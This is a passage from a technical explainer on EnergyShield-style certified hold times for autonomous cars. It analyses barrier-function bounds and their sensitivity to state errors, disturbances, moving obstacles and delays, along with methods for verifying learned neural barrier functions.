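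Neither paper includes a test on a real vehicle, and no later test of either system seems to have appeared by October 2026. Odema's doctoral dissertation, *Hardware/Software Co-design Methodologies for Efficient AI Systems and Applications* (2024), has a chapter on EnergyShield that reports the same experiments. *Safely scheduling offloading of computing tasks for an autonomous vehicle* (2024), a US patent application by Al Faruque, Sakr and colleagues, describes a car that offloads only if a reply is expected within a maximum acceptable wait. The University of California offers the technology for licensing and says it can be applied to various controllers, safety functions and autonomous systems, but its listing mentions no vehicle trial or commercial use. The published simulations cover four controllers for one kind of vehicle, with one barrier function.

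## How much of the true remaining time does the bound give away?

For a car driving straight at an obstacle, EnergyShield's formula certifies only a small part of the remaining time, and the share is smaller at greater distances. The table below applies the formula to a car at a constant 12.5 metres per second, using the ShieldNN values and Lipschitz constants from the earlier examples. All times in this section are worked examples, not results that Odema and colleagues report.

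| Distance to obstacle | Certified time | Exit time | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 4 ms | 25 ms | 17% |
| 10 m | 21 ms | 185 ms | 11% |
| 20 m | 42 ms | 985 ms | 4% |
| 50 m | 51 ms | 3,385 ms | 1.5% |
| 100 m | 54 ms | 7,385 ms | 0.7% |

At 10 metres the car is nine full sampling periods from leaving the safe set, but the monitor does not allow it to wait even one. The bound certifies the largest share of the exit time, about 19 per cent, at the edge of the safe set.

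### The ceiling at 57 milliseconds

For this heading, h levels off at 0.13 as the distance to the obstacle grows, so the certified time never exceeds about 57 milliseconds. A car one kilometre from the obstacle would take 79 seconds to reach the boundary, but the bound still certifies only about 57 milliseconds.

Halving the car's speed doubles the certified time, provided the engineer recalculates L_f, because the state speed and L_f are both proportional to the car's speed. But at any speed, the car can travel at most 71 centimetres towards the obstacle during one certified hold.

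For a car driving head-on at top speed, the formula cannot give waits as long as the published four to five samples, but it gives longer waits at headings closer to side-on. For a car 20 metres away and driving straight, it allows a wait of at least four samples if the car points no more than about 21 degrees inward from side-on. This is consistent with the published waits but does not reproduce them, because the constants in the simulation are unknown.

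At 21 degrees inward, the car would pass 18.7 metres from the obstacle and never leave the safe set. Its exit time is therefore infinite, so the bound leaves out nearly all of the remaining safe time even where the certified times are longest.

### Where the time goes

*Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) names three things that determine how badly a system can break its safety limit between samples: the sampling period, how sharply the dynamics can change, and the steepness of the barrier function. All three shorten the certified time as well. For the car at 20 metres, they can be separated by adding one pessimistic step at a time:

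| Calculation | Time |
|---|---|
| True exit time | 985 ms |
| h always falls at its steepest slope times the state speed | 101 ms |
| The state speed may also grow exponentially (sharp form) | 65 ms |
| The state moves at its final speed for the whole hold (looser form) | 52 ms |
| Extra factor of √2 | 42 ms |
| Rounded down to whole samples | 40 ms |

The exponential shortens the guaranteed time by only 36 milliseconds here, even though it is the most alarming part of the formula. None of that reduction is necessary, because the state speed of a car driving straight at an obstacle is constant. The effect varies widely between machines. Breeden and colleagues found that removing the exponential from a safety margin for turning a spacecraft cut the margin from 14.2 to 2.9, a far smaller change than for their wheeled robot.

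Nearly all the loss comes from the first step. At 20 metres, h is falling at 0.031 per second, and the rate rises to 0.21 per second by the time the car reaches the boundary. The bound uses a constant rate of 0.79 per second, the product of L_h and the state speed.

The slope of h is greatest about 6 metres from the obstacle, at a heading of about 144 degrees. There, h changes by 0.057 per radian of turning and 0.028 per metre of movement. For the car at 20 metres, h changes by only 0.0025 per metre. The car is not turning, but the bound applies the greatest slope, which comes mostly from turning, to every metre it moves.

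Because the bound uses the total speed, it is also the same whether the car is approaching or leaving. A car 20 metres from the obstacle and driving directly away has an h of 0.2 and a certified time of 72 milliseconds, although it will never leave the safe set. A car 4.1 metres from the obstacle and also driving away has a certified time of 5 milliseconds and cannot wait at all.

Rounding shortens a certified time at the 57-millisecond ceiling by 17 milliseconds. A shorter period would reduce this loss, but the system or its hardware usually determines the period, as *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) notes about sampling times in general.

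The safe set itself gives away some time that doesn't appear in the table. A car heading straight for the obstacle at 12.5 metres per second takes 295 milliseconds to travel from the edge of the safe set, at 7.7 metres, to the forbidden disc. It needs only part of that time to turn, since geometry shows that at full steering lock it can just miss the disc if it starts turning at 5.5 metres. The other 2.2 metres, or 178 milliseconds, are lost because the barrier function doesn't follow the true boundary of the states from which the car can still avoid the disc. No formula for the certified time can recover this loss without a different barrier function, which Ferlez and colleagues' program would have to check.

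### Better arithmetic with the same h

The sharp form of the bound, which omits the √2, increases the guaranteed time at 20 metres from 51 to 65 milliseconds, or from two whole samples to three.

Another option is to replace the exponential with a cap on speed, as Breeden and colleagues did in their margins. With the car's state speed capped at 12.8, h takes at least h0/(0.0635 × 12.8), or 98 milliseconds, to reach zero. *Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk Assessment* (2024) uses such a margin in a planner for self-driving cars. The margin is the product of the Lipschitz constant, top speed and time step.

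The cap guarantees less time than the sharp form when the car's state speed starts low. With the obstacle 20 metres directly to its side, the car gets 202 milliseconds from the cap and 317 from the sharp form. Both limits on the state speed hold, so an engineer can assume the speed grows exponentially until it reaches the cap and then stays there. This guarantees 368 milliseconds, more than either limit alone.

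A bigger improvement comes from not splitting the fall of h into a slope and a speed. Ferlez and colleagues give its exact rate of change:

ḣ = v · [ (σ/2r̄) · sin(ξ/2) · ( sin(ξ − β)/r + sin(β)/ℓ_r ) + cos(ξ − β)/r² ].

An engineer can search this expression for the fastest fall anywhere in the safe set, under any steering angle. With the ShieldNN values, it is about 0.49 per second. Dividing h0 by this rate gives a certified time of 165 milliseconds at 20 metres, or eight whole samples. This version is simpler than the published one because the monitor no longer needs the state speed, the two Lipschitz constants or an exponential, and it certifies almost four times as much time.

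If the monitor also accounts for the steering angle, it can use the barrier function's fastest rate of decrease for that angle alone. For straight steering, this rate is about 0.23 per second, which guarantees 349 milliseconds of safety.

### A different function for the same safe set

None of these changes removes the ceiling, because h still levels off at 0.13. Changing the shape of h does.

The distance between the car and the boundary for its heading,

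h = r − r_min(ξ)

is positive, zero and negative in the same places as the original, but it keeps growing as the car gets farther away. At 20 metres it equals 12.3.

Its steepest slope is about 3.69, again mostly because of the heading, since the boundary moves by 3.55 metres per radian near the head-on position. The sharp form without the √2 gives 117 milliseconds at 20 metres and 202 at 50 metres, where the original function gives 80. The guaranteed time no longer has a ceiling, but it grows only with the logarithm of the distance.

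Dividing the margin by its fastest possible rate of fall works much better with the new function, which can fall by at most 23.7 metres per second under any steering. In the worst case, the car closes in at 11.2 metres per second while its turning pushes the boundary outward at 12.5. At 20 metres, the margin is 12.3 metres, so the certified time is 12.3/23.7 seconds, or 520 milliseconds. This time grows in proportion to the margin.

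With straight steering, the bound is exact for a car heading directly at the obstacle. As a car drives straight, its heading relative to the obstacle can only turn away, so the boundary never moves outward. The margin falls by at most 12.5 metres per second, and dividing the margin by that rate gives 985 milliseconds, the true exit time for the head-on car. For other headings the bound is still sound but may be far too short, because a car that will miss the obstacle never uses up its margin.

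The monitor can use any function that is positive in the same states as the original h, even if that function doesn't satisfy the barrier condition. The shield can keep h and its proof. EnergyShield's shield already compares the car's distance with r_min, so the monitor could reuse that value.

The original h works poorly in the monitor because it is steep near the obstacle and nearly flat far away, so a bound that assumes the steepest slope everywhere fails to count most of the distance. The ideal function would fall at the same rate everywhere. The exit time itself does this, dropping by one second every second, but calculating it is the hard problem that the bound was meant to avoid.

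### Units and local constants

The choice of units matters for this car too, because its state mixes metres with radians. If the engineer measures distance in units of 4 metres, L_f falls from 12.5 to about 3.6 per second, because a turn has a smaller numerical effect on the approach speed. The product of L_h and the state speed hardly changes. With the original h, the sharp form of the bound rises from 65 to 87 milliseconds, and EnergyShield's own formula rises from 42 to 59.

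The car can't travel far during a short hold, so the bound can use constants that hold only near the current state. With the state measured in metres and radians, this raises the guaranteed time at 20 metres only from 65 to 68 milliseconds. The gain is small because h changes by 0.06 per radian for a car facing the obstacle, whether near or far, and the approach speed is just as sensitive to the heading.

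The two remedies work well together. Suppose the engineer measures distance in units of 20 metres and considers only the states that the car could reach within a given time. In 0.58 seconds the car can't get closer than 12.75 metres to the obstacle, and with the constants for that region, the sharp form certifies all 0.58 seconds. The same unit would be a poor choice with constants for the whole safe set, because h would be very steep close to the obstacle.

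Breeden and colleagues found the same uneven benefit in simulations. They tested margins built from Lipschitz constants and a speed cap, computed either over the whole safe set (global) or over only the states within reach (local). The spacecraft reached its target direction with the local margin but not with the global one. The wheeled robot turned away from its target with both.

### Starting from the current rate of fall

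The best general remedy is the second-derivative method described earlier, solved for time. At 20 metres, the original h changes at a rate of v/r², or 0.031 per second. With straight steering, that rate can grow by at most 2v²/r³ per second, where r is now the shortest distance the car could reach during the hold.

To check a hold of t seconds, the monitor calculates that shortest distance, 20 − 12.5t, and uses it to bound how quickly the rate can grow. It approves the hold if the resulting bound on h is not negative at the end. The longest hold that passes is about 711 milliseconds, or 72 per cent of the exit time. At 10 metres it is 168 of 185 milliseconds, or 91 per cent, so the bound gives away a smaller share of the remaining time when less time remains.

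Here are the main results together, in milliseconds, for the head-on car:

| Method | 10 m | 20 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyShield's formula | 21 | 42 | 51 |
| Sharp form without √2 | 31 | 65 | 80 |
| Same, with distance in units of 4 m | 36 | 87 | 114 |
| Speed cap | 37 | 98 | 135 |
| Original h, fastest fall under any steering | 62 | 165 | 227 |
| r − r_min, sharp form without √2 | 39 | 117 | 202 |
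| r − r_min, fastest fall under any steering | 97 | 520 | 1,786 |
| Original h, current rate and local limit, straight steering | 168 | 711 | 2,350 |
| r − r_min, fastest fall with straight steering | 185 | 985 | 3,385 |
| Exit time | 185 | 985 | 3,385 |

### What the remedies cost

Most of the work is in proving the constants, and very little is left for the car's computer. Each row in the table needs at most a few dozen arithmetic operations, apart from logarithms and exponentials, which the engineer can replace with stored thresholds.

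An engineer can often use calculus to find a Lipschitz constant, which is a single worst case. Finding the fastest rate at which h can fall requires searching over every distance, heading and steering angle, including the values between grid points. This is easy for a car described by three numbers. Yang and colleagues, whose self-triggered controller needs limits of the same kind, concede that deriving them for nonlinear systems "might not be trivial".

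Local limits require some computation while the system is running. Breeden and colleagues found them for the wheeled robot by optimising over its reachable states at every step. The spacecraft's reachable states were harder to calculate during operation, so they used a ball around the current state. The formula for the ball's radius divides by 1 − L·T, where L limits how quickly the motion can change and T is the hold time, so it works only while L·T is below one. With the car's L_f of 12.5 per second, in metres and radians, the formula would fail for holds of 80 milliseconds or longer.

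For larger systems, even a bound over one interval can be difficult to compute. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026), which deals with groups of agents, calls the exact worst-case error over a sampling interval intractable in general and replaces it with an upper bound. EnergyShield's formula has an advantage in such cases because it needs only two constants and the current state, and it works for any machine for which an engineer can supply them.

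Tighter bounds also depend more on their assumptions. If a monitor certifies only 42 of the 985 milliseconds remaining, the guarantee can still hold despite a fair amount of model error, because the uncertified time happens to serve as a margin. Certifying all 985 removes that margin, so the engineer must allow for errors explicitly.

### When a short certified time is enough

When the certified time is short, the car falls back on its own computer, which wastes energy but does not cause a crash. Near an obstacle, the designers want this fallback anyway. In *SEO*, too, a car that is close to an obstacle and heading straight for it runs its detectors at near-full capacity.

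The benefit of a longer time depends on how long replies take. In the queue that Odema and colleagues simulated, ignoring transmission time, going from 42 to 98 milliseconds would raise the permitted wait from one sample to three, and the share of replies that arrive within it from about 47 to 84 per cent. Going to 165 milliseconds would permit a wait of seven samples, within which about 99 per cent of replies would arrive.

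If the car starts a new request as soon as a reply arrives, it gains practically nothing from a certified time of half a second. If it always waits until the deadline, longer times keep saving energy, but with diminishing returns. Waiting one sample saves at most 50 per cent of the network's energy, waiting seven saves at most 87.5 per cent, and waiting 48, the most that the exit time at 20 metres would allow, saves at most 98 per cent. Waiting 48 samples instead of seven would therefore save about 10 percentage points more, but the car would have to drive 12 metres without correcting its steering.

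EnergyShield's published bound is too short for a backup controller that is slow to start. If the controller needed 100 milliseconds to take over, a monitor using this bound could never certify enough time for a car heading toward an obstacle at top speed, even from a kilometre away. Such a system would need one of the tighter bounds.

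## When is the promised time too long?

If the certified time is too long, a car can keep applying the same action after it has left the safe set, while a time that is too short wastes energy. The mathematics rules out a time that is too long, provided that the state and model are exact, the obstacle is fixed, the action is constant and the computation finishes on time.

For a car driving straight at an obstacle, the published bound is so short that it remains safe despite large errors in the measured distance. At a measured distance of 20 metres, the formula of Odema and colleagues certifies 42 milliseconds, which would be too long only if the true distance were less than 8.2 metres. This protection is accidental, and the tightest bound in the previous section lacks it. That bound certified all 985 milliseconds, and a distance error of half a metre makes that 40 milliseconds too long. The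 published formula can also fail if the car is circling the obstacle at a constant distance, because the certified time is then infinite and a very small error can make it wrong.

### Errors in the measured state

Suppose the estimated state is within ε of the true one. The true h can then be lower than the calculated h0 by up to L_h·ε, and the true state speed can be higher than ‖f0‖ by up to L_f·ε. Putting both into the sharp form gives

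t = (1/L_f) · ln(1 + L_f·(h0 − L_h·ε) / (L_h·(‖f0‖ + L_f·ε))).

If L_h·ε is as large as h0, the monitor has to return zero, because the car may already be outside the safe set.

For the car 20 metres from the obstacle at 12.5 metres per second, an ε of 0.5 lowers h from 0.08 to 0.048 and raises the state speed from 12.5 to 18.75. The certified time falls from 65 to 33 milliseconds under the sharp form and from 42 to 22 under the published formula. Under the published formula, the car then no longer has time to wait for a reply, and any ε above about 0.04 has the same effect. Since h never exceeds 0.13 for a car facing the obstacle, an ε of about 2 would leave no certified time at any distance.

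Much of this loss comes from using one number, ε, for errors in both metres and radians. An ε of 0.5 allows a distance error of 50 centimetres, but also a heading error of 29 degrees. If the engineer knows the distance to within 50 centimetres, the heading to within 2 degrees and the speed exactly, the lowest possible h is 0.079 and the state speed hardly changes. The published formula then gives a guaranteed time of 41.7 milliseconds, so the car can still wait.

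The error bound ε is harder to find than to use. A perception network can be accurate on thousands of test images and badly wrong on the next one, so its largest error in testing is not a guaranteed maximum. The EnergyShield simulations don't help to find ε, because the car received exact positions even in the "noisy" version.

The shield needs a correction as well. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) requires a single action that is safe for every true state that could have produced the estimate. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues combined this requirement with a backup controller in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) and demonstrated the combination on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

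*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) subtracts an error margin from the barrier function h, so that a safe estimate implies a safe true state. There may be no available action that keeps the estimate inside the resulting smaller set, so the paper has to prove separately that one exists. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) seeks to keep the system in the original safe set when the error is small, and only in an enlarged set when the error is larger. A monitor that measures time to the edge of the original set can rely on the enlarged-set guarantee only if the enlarged set is also free of harmful states and the shield works throughout it.

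### Disturbances and an inexact model

Wind, a slope or skidding tyres can move a car in ways that the model leaves out. Suppose these effects change the state at a rate of at most d, in any direction and at any moment. After the state has travelled a path of length s, the model accounts for a speed of at most ‖f0‖ + L_f·s, and the disturbance adds at most d. The path therefore grows no faster than

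‖f0‖ + d + L_f·s.

This is the same compound growth as in the original derivation, with a higher starting speed, so the certified time is

t = (1/L_f) · ln(1 + L_f·h0 / (L_h·(‖f0‖ + d))).

The disturbance does not have to be smooth, since the argument uses only its size.

For the car at 20 metres, a d of 2 shortens the sharp form's certified time from 65 to 59 milliseconds. The effect is much greater for a car that the model predicts will barely change state. The circling car in the earlier example was 4.6 metres from the obstacle and had a state speed of zero. A d of 0.1 cuts its certified time from infinity to 0.27 seconds. Part of this cut is pessimism, but an infinite time is wrong because a steady sideways drift of 0.1 metres per second would carry the circle across the boundary within roughly five seconds.

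Model errors can be converted into a value of d. In the bicycle model, an error of one radian in the steering angle β can change the car's motion by up to about 14 units per second, in metres and radians. If the real steering angle differs from the commanded one by up to 6 degrees, d is about 1.5. At 20 metres, the published formula no longer guarantees a one-sample wait when d is greater than about 1.

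An engineer can reduce d by estimating the disturbance while the system runs. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) adds the estimate to the model, so the margin only has to cover the estimation error. But the bound on that error depends on how quickly the disturbance can change, and includes a part that dies away only after the estimator has run for a while. A monitor would also have to allow for changes during the hold, when it takes no new estimate. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) combines disturbances, estimation errors and movement between samples into one margin for the barrier condition, using Lipschitz constants much as the formulas here do.

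Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, compared several ways of handling an unknown force in simulation. A robot had to follow a circle that lay inside a forbidden sphere, while a force alternately pushed it away from the sphere's centre and pulled it inwards. These are averages over ten trials:

| Controller | Time spent inside the forbidden sphere | Average distance from its surface |
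|---|---|---|
| Assumes the worst force within an estimated limit | 0% | 1.59 m |
| Adapts to the force, after tuning | 42.5% | 0.28 m |
| Learns the force and an approximate error limit | 0% | 0.36 m |
| Learns the force and a stricter error limit | 0% | 2.62 m |

The tuned adaptive controller kept the robot outside the sphere when the force did not change direction, but failed when it did. The third controller looks like the best compromise, although its guarantee is much weaker than a reader might infer from the zero. Pan and colleagues set its error limit to cover the true force only 60 per cent of the time, and it covered the force 64 per cent of the time. With the stricter limit, which comes from a theorem that needs fewer approximations, the robot stayed even farther from the sphere than it did with the worst-case controller.

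A certified time based on a limit of this kind also holds only with some probability. At 50 sampling periods a second, a value of d that is right 99 per cent of the time is too low about once every two seconds. Most of those failures would be harmless, but the guarantee would not cover them.

### The collisions that remained with the shield on

ShieldNN gives some evidence of how an inexact model affects a real test. Ferlez and colleagues recorded three collisions while training one agent with the shield on, although their proof rules out any. They also tested three agents with the shield on, for 200 runs each. The agent that had trained without obstacles collided once, and the other two never did. Moving the obstacles at random gave the same results.

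The paper reports three collisions in training but gives two different numbers of training runs. The description of the experiment and a later passage about kerbs give 6,000, while the results give 60,000 twice. The collision rate is therefore either one in 2,000 runs or one in 20,000. One in 2,000 is safer to assume because the lower count comes from the description of the experiment.

Ferlez and colleagues believe that the collisions happened because the simulated car does not move exactly like the bicycle model. This is plausible, and errors in the obstacle positions were not the cause, because the shield received perfect ones. But they did not measure how the car's motion differs from the model's, so there is no value of d to put into the formula. Their proof also assumes that the shield corrects the steering continuously, which a digital simulation does not do. And the shield tracked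 only the nearest obstacle, which may not be the most dangerous one. Collision counts also miss smaller violations, in which the car enters the forbidden disc without hitting anything.

### Obstacles that move

The car's state is measured relative to the obstacle, so it changes when either one moves. An obstacle moving at speed w changes the distance by at most w metres per second and the heading by at most w/r radians per second. If r is more than a metre, the combined effect is at most w, so the engineer can add w to the state speed, as with d.

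The table applies each correction to the head-on car at 20 metres. All the figures are worked examples:

| Correction | Sharp form | Published formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 ms | 42 ms |
| State error ε of 0.5 | 33 ms | 22 ms |
| Disturbance d of 2 | 59 ms | 38 ms |
| Pedestrian walking at up to 1.5 m/s | 60 ms | 39 ms |
| ε of 0.1, d of 1 and the same pedestrian | 51 ms | 33 ms |

The car can wait one sample under the published formula. Each correction removes that wait, even though the car actually stays safe for far longer than any of these figures.

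Leaving the obstacle's movement out of the tight bound is dangerous because the certified time can then be too long. If the pedestrian walks straight towards the car at 1.5 metres per second, the car leaves the safe set after 879 milliseconds, but the uncorrected bound certifies 985 milliseconds. The pedestrian can reduce the margin r − r_min by at most 1.65 metres per second, including the effect on the heading. Adding this to the car's 12.5 metres per second gives a sound time of 870 milliseconds. The published formula gives the circling car an infinite certified time, but the car leaves the safe set after about 0.2 seconds if the pedestrian walks towards it.

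A speed cap allows for movement in every direction, which is more cautious than necessary if the car can measure where the obstacle is going. Suppose the obstacle is a vehicle 20 metres ahead, driving away at 10 metres per second. With only a 10-metre-per-second cap, the tight bound gives 0.52 seconds. If the monitor can use the vehicle's measured velocity, and the vehicle is known to stay in its lane and brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, the margin lasts at least 1.48 seconds.

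The shield can still fail after the time is corrected for the obstacle's motion. When a car at the edge of the safe set is facing a fixed obstacle at 12.5 metres per second, full steering lock makes h rise by 0.022 per second. A pedestrian walking towards the car at 1.5 metres per second subtracts 0.025 per second from that rate, so even full lock cannot keep the car in the safe set. The steering can compensate for a pedestrian walking at up to about 1.3 metres per second, and this limit halves if the car is travelling at half the speed. The engineer therefore has to include the obstacle's top speed when choosing the barrier function and safe set, as well as when calculating the time.

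### When the network keeps acting

If the controller sends new actions during the interval, a time certified for one constant action no longer applies.

One remedy treats the car and its controller as a single system. Its motion changes with the state directly, and also because the network changes the steering as the state changes. If the network's own Lipschitz constant is L_n, and L_u limits how much the steering can affect the motion, the formula has to use

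L_f + L_u·L_n

in place of L_f. For this car L_u is about 14.

The other remedy covers every steering angle the car can use. The monitor replaces ‖f0‖ with the highest state speed that any of these angles could produce from the current state, and L_f has to hold for all of them. This remedy needs no information about the network.

Take the car that is driving straight at 12.5 metres per second with the obstacle 20 metres directly to its side. The sharp form gives these times:

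| Steering during the interval | Certified time |
|---|---|
| Held straight | 317 ms |
| Network with L_n = 0.1 | 293 ms |
| Network with L_n = 1 | 178 ms |
| Network with L_n = 10 | 42 ms |
| Any steering the car can produce | 143 ms |

Knowing the network's constant helps only if the constant is small. With L_n = 10, the monitor gets a better bound by ignoring the network. For the car heading straight at the obstacle from 20 metres, covering all steering angles does not shorten the guaranteed time, because the state changes fastest with the wheels straight. The 65 milliseconds from the sharp form are valid for any steering, provided the speed stays constant.

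L_n is especially hard to find for a camera-based controller. The formula uses the network's sensitivity to the car's state, not just to the pixels, and a small movement of the car can change the image a lot. A shield that switches instantly to full lock, as EnergyShield's does on paper, has no finite Lipschitz constant. A bound on the fall of h under any steering, as calculated in the previous section, avoids both problems.

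### Several obstacles

Using the shortest of the certified times for several obstacles is sound while the car holds its current action. But when the car has to change its action, the shields for different obstacles may require different actions.

Suppose two pedestrians stand 3 metres apart, and a car is driving at 12.5 metres per second towards the midpoint between them. When the car is 8 metres from the line between them, it is inside the safe set for each pedestrian. If it drives straight on, it reaches the boundaries of both sets after 93 milliseconds. The shield for the pedestrian on the left then requires β to be at least 23 degrees to the right, and the other shield requires at least 23 degrees to the left, so no steering angle satisfies both.

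In this example the car can still avoid a crash, because steering at full lock to either side would take it around both forbidden discs. But neither direction passes both shields' checks, so the proof no longer applies. Treating the pedestrians as one obstacle with a forbidden disc of 5.5 metres would remove the conflict. With the same σ, the safe set would then end 10.6 metres in front of the pair, so the car would have to start steering before it reached its position in the example. The engineer would also have to verify the barrier function for the larger disc.

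*Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* replaces the single number h with a matrix, which can represent several limits together. For a function to be valid, every state must have at least one action that satisfies the combined condition, and checking each obstacle separately does not establish that such an action exists.

A car can also hit something that the barrier function does not include, such as the kerb in the ShieldNN tests. An agent trained without the shield hit the kerb in 8 per cent of runs, compared with 30 per cent for an agent trained with it. Ferlez and colleagues explain that the shield turns the car away from obstacles and so makes it more likely to reach the side of the road.

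### Actions that take effect late

A command can be late because the computer has not finished computing it or because the steering takes time to respond. In both cases the old action lasts longer, and the new one starts from a state the controller did not measure.

*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) handles a known delay by predicting the state in which the new action will take effect. The controller stores the commands it has already sent, simulates their effect, and checks the barrier condition at the predicted state. This is the remedy suggested earlier for EnergyShield's one-sample delay. Prediction cannot protect the system before the first new action takes effect, so the proof assumes that the system stays safe until then.

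A simulated Segway had to stay within half a metre of its starting point. With the ordinary barrier condition, it did so at 40 updates a second but failed at 20, and also failed with a delay of 30 milliseconds. With a condition that allowed for estimation errors and movement between updates, it stayed within the limit. The failures show that a delay of a few hundredths of a second can matter for an unstable machine.

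Prediction also makes the other errors larger. Over a delay D, a state error ε and a disturbance d can grow to

ε·exp(L_f·D) + d·(exp(L_f·D) − 1)/L_f.

For the car, with ε = 0.1 and d = 1, the error after one 20-millisecond sample can be 0.15. The monitor should use this larger value when it calculates the certified time from the predicted state.

The certified time has to cover the wait, the onboard computation and the delay before the steering responds. For the car at 20 metres, one sample of waiting and one of computation take 40 of the 42 milliseconds, leaving 2 for the steering to respond. EnergyShield's theorem also requires the onboard networks to finish within one sampling period every time. If one run takes longer, the car holds its action until the next sample, for 60 milliseconds in total. An engineer therefore needs a guaranteed worst-case computing time, not just an average.

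### What the car must still be able to do

When a certified time ends, the car is still inside the safe set but may be at its edge. To stay inside, it needs a working shield, a sufficiently accurate state estimate and enough steering or braking. The certified time is calculated without checking whether the car has any of these.

The barrier function for the earlier car, which coasts towards a wall at 20 metres per second, is based on braking at 5 metres per second squared. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4, the certified time of 1.0 second is still correct, because the car does not brake during that time. But when the second ends, the car is 40 metres from the wall and needs 50 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 9 metres per second.

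The brakes may also respond late. If they take 0.2 seconds to reach full force, the coasting car uses up 4 metres of margin before it starts to slow. It therefore has to send the braking command within 0.8 seconds, while h is still at least 4 metres. In general, a system can wait no longer than the certified time minus the longest delay before the recovery action takes effect.

For a car facing an obstacle, the safe set's 178-millisecond margin leaves the steering some room for error. But the shield's proof does not cover that time, and an ordinary steering system might need longer than that to turn the wheels from straight ahead to full lock. Designers who rely on the certified time should therefore test recovery from the edge of the safe set with the slowest steering and weakest brakes they expect.

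## Can the barrier function itself be learned?

The car's barrier function is a short formula because distance and heading are enough to describe a car and one fixed obstacle. Such formulas are rare, and engineers often search for them with sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, point out that this method generally works only if the machine's motion, the effect of its actions and the barrier function are all polynomials. The engineer also has to choose suitable terms for the polynomial in advance.

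Many machines are too complicated for this. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024), for example, studies a delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The drone's own state has eight numbers, and its controller and barrier function also receive the states of the eight nearest drones.

A neural network can serve as the barrier function, and engineers often train it together with the neural network controller. The training program samples many states and adds a penalty whenever the barrier network gives a negative score to a starting state or a positive score to an unsafe one. It adds another penalty whenever the score falls faster than the barrier condition allows, then adjusts both networks to reduce the total penalty.

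A low total is evidence only about the sampled states. Yu and colleagues tested a drone controller and barrier function trained with SABLAS, an established method of this kind, and found that the barrier condition held only 45 per cent of the time in flight.

### What a certified time needs from h

A learned network can serve as h even if it is not a true barrier function, because the certified time for a held action depends on h only through its current value and L_h. The network must never be positive outside the safe set, and L_h must be a proven upper bound on the network's slope. If the network is negative at some safe states, the monitor certifies less time, but its guarantees still hold.

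A proven limit on the network's error lets an engineer correct its output so that it is positive only inside the safe set. Suppose a network approximates the car's margin, r − r_min, and never overestimates it by more than 0.5 metres. The engineer subtracts 0.5 metres from every output, so an output of 12.3 metres at 20 metres from the obstacle becomes 11.8.

The barrier condition matters when the hold ends. If a network had learned only the distance to the wall, so that h = d, a monitor could correctly certify the coasting car from the earlier example for the full 3.0 seconds before impact, even though the car can coast for only 1.0 second and still brake in time. A learned function therefore also needs a proof that the machine can stay in the safe set after the hold.

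### Tracing the safe set of a small network

Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, start with a trained network and search for a region where it is provably a barrier function. The network has a single hidden layer of ReLUs. Time advances in steps, so the proof has to show that if h is zero or positive now, it will still be zero or positive one step later. (Their own convention reverses the sign of h.)

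The algorithm covers the harmless states with boxes. For each box, a tool called CROWN calculates a lower bound on the value of h one step later. If this bound is zero or positive, the algorithm keeps the box. Otherwise it splits the box into smaller ones, for which CROWN usually gives tighter bounds, and repeats the check until the boxes reach a minimum size.

The algorithm then finds where h is positive. Each ReLU switches on or off along a flat surface, which is a straight line if the state has two numbers. These surfaces cut the state space into pieces on which h is linear. Starting from a state with positive h, the algorithm moves from piece to piece, crossing a shared face only if h is positive somewhere on it. When it finds no new pieces, it has traced one complete connected region where h is positive. If the whole region lies inside the boxes the algorithm kept, every state in the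 region leads to another state with a safe score.

A single step could still carry the system across a gap into a separate region that the algorithm has not checked. The algorithm therefore searches the surrounding area and accepts the first region only if no others are within reach.

Vaisi and colleagues tested the algorithm on an inverted pendulum with two state variables and a bicycle with three. The pendulum's barrier network had 20 neurons, and its complete check took about 9 seconds on a laptop. The bicycle's had 10 neurons and took about 18 seconds. The bicycle test is artificial because its harmless region includes tilts of up to 2 radians (115 degrees), although a bicycle lying flat on the ground is tilted by only 90 degrees.

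The number of pieces grows quickly with more neurons or state numbers. With two state numbers, 32 neurons can create at most 529 pieces and 64 neurons at most 2,081, about four times as many. The measured running time also roughly quadrupled. With eight state numbers, as for the drone, 64 neurons could create up to about 5.1 billion pieces, although the algorithm would visit only those connected through the safe set.

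The proof also applies to a learned model of each machine, which Vaisi and colleagues trained on 2,000 random examples. If the model's prediction can be wrong by up to e in one step, the real machine may leave the safe set even though the model stays inside. Requiring h to be at least L_h·e, rather than at least zero, after each step would cover this error, but the engineer would have to prove that the error never exceeds e.

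Another constant in the pendulum test is doubtful. The search for other islands uses a limit on how far apart one step can move two nearby states. Vaisi and colleagues estimated this limit at 0.8, but for the pendulum's equations it must be at least 1.01. The mistake is probably harmless here because the search area is more than twice as wide as it needs to be.

### Bounding larger networks

Vertovec and colleagues' method doesn't list the linear pieces, so it also works for networks with smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. It divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and checks each one separately.

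Within a cell, the method replaces every curve in the network with one straight line above it and one below. It carries these lines through the layers to get upper and lower linear bounds on h. The barrier condition also depends on the slope of h, which is a product of terms from each layer, so the method bounds those products too. It approximates the machine's motion with a linear formula and a bound on the error.

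Combining these gives linear bounds on the barrier condition under the best available action. If the lower bound is never negative, the cell passes. If the upper bound is negative at a state where h is positive, that state is a counterexample, and the network is not a barrier function for the chosen α. If neither test is conclusive, the method splits the cell in two along its longest edge and repeats the tests on each half.

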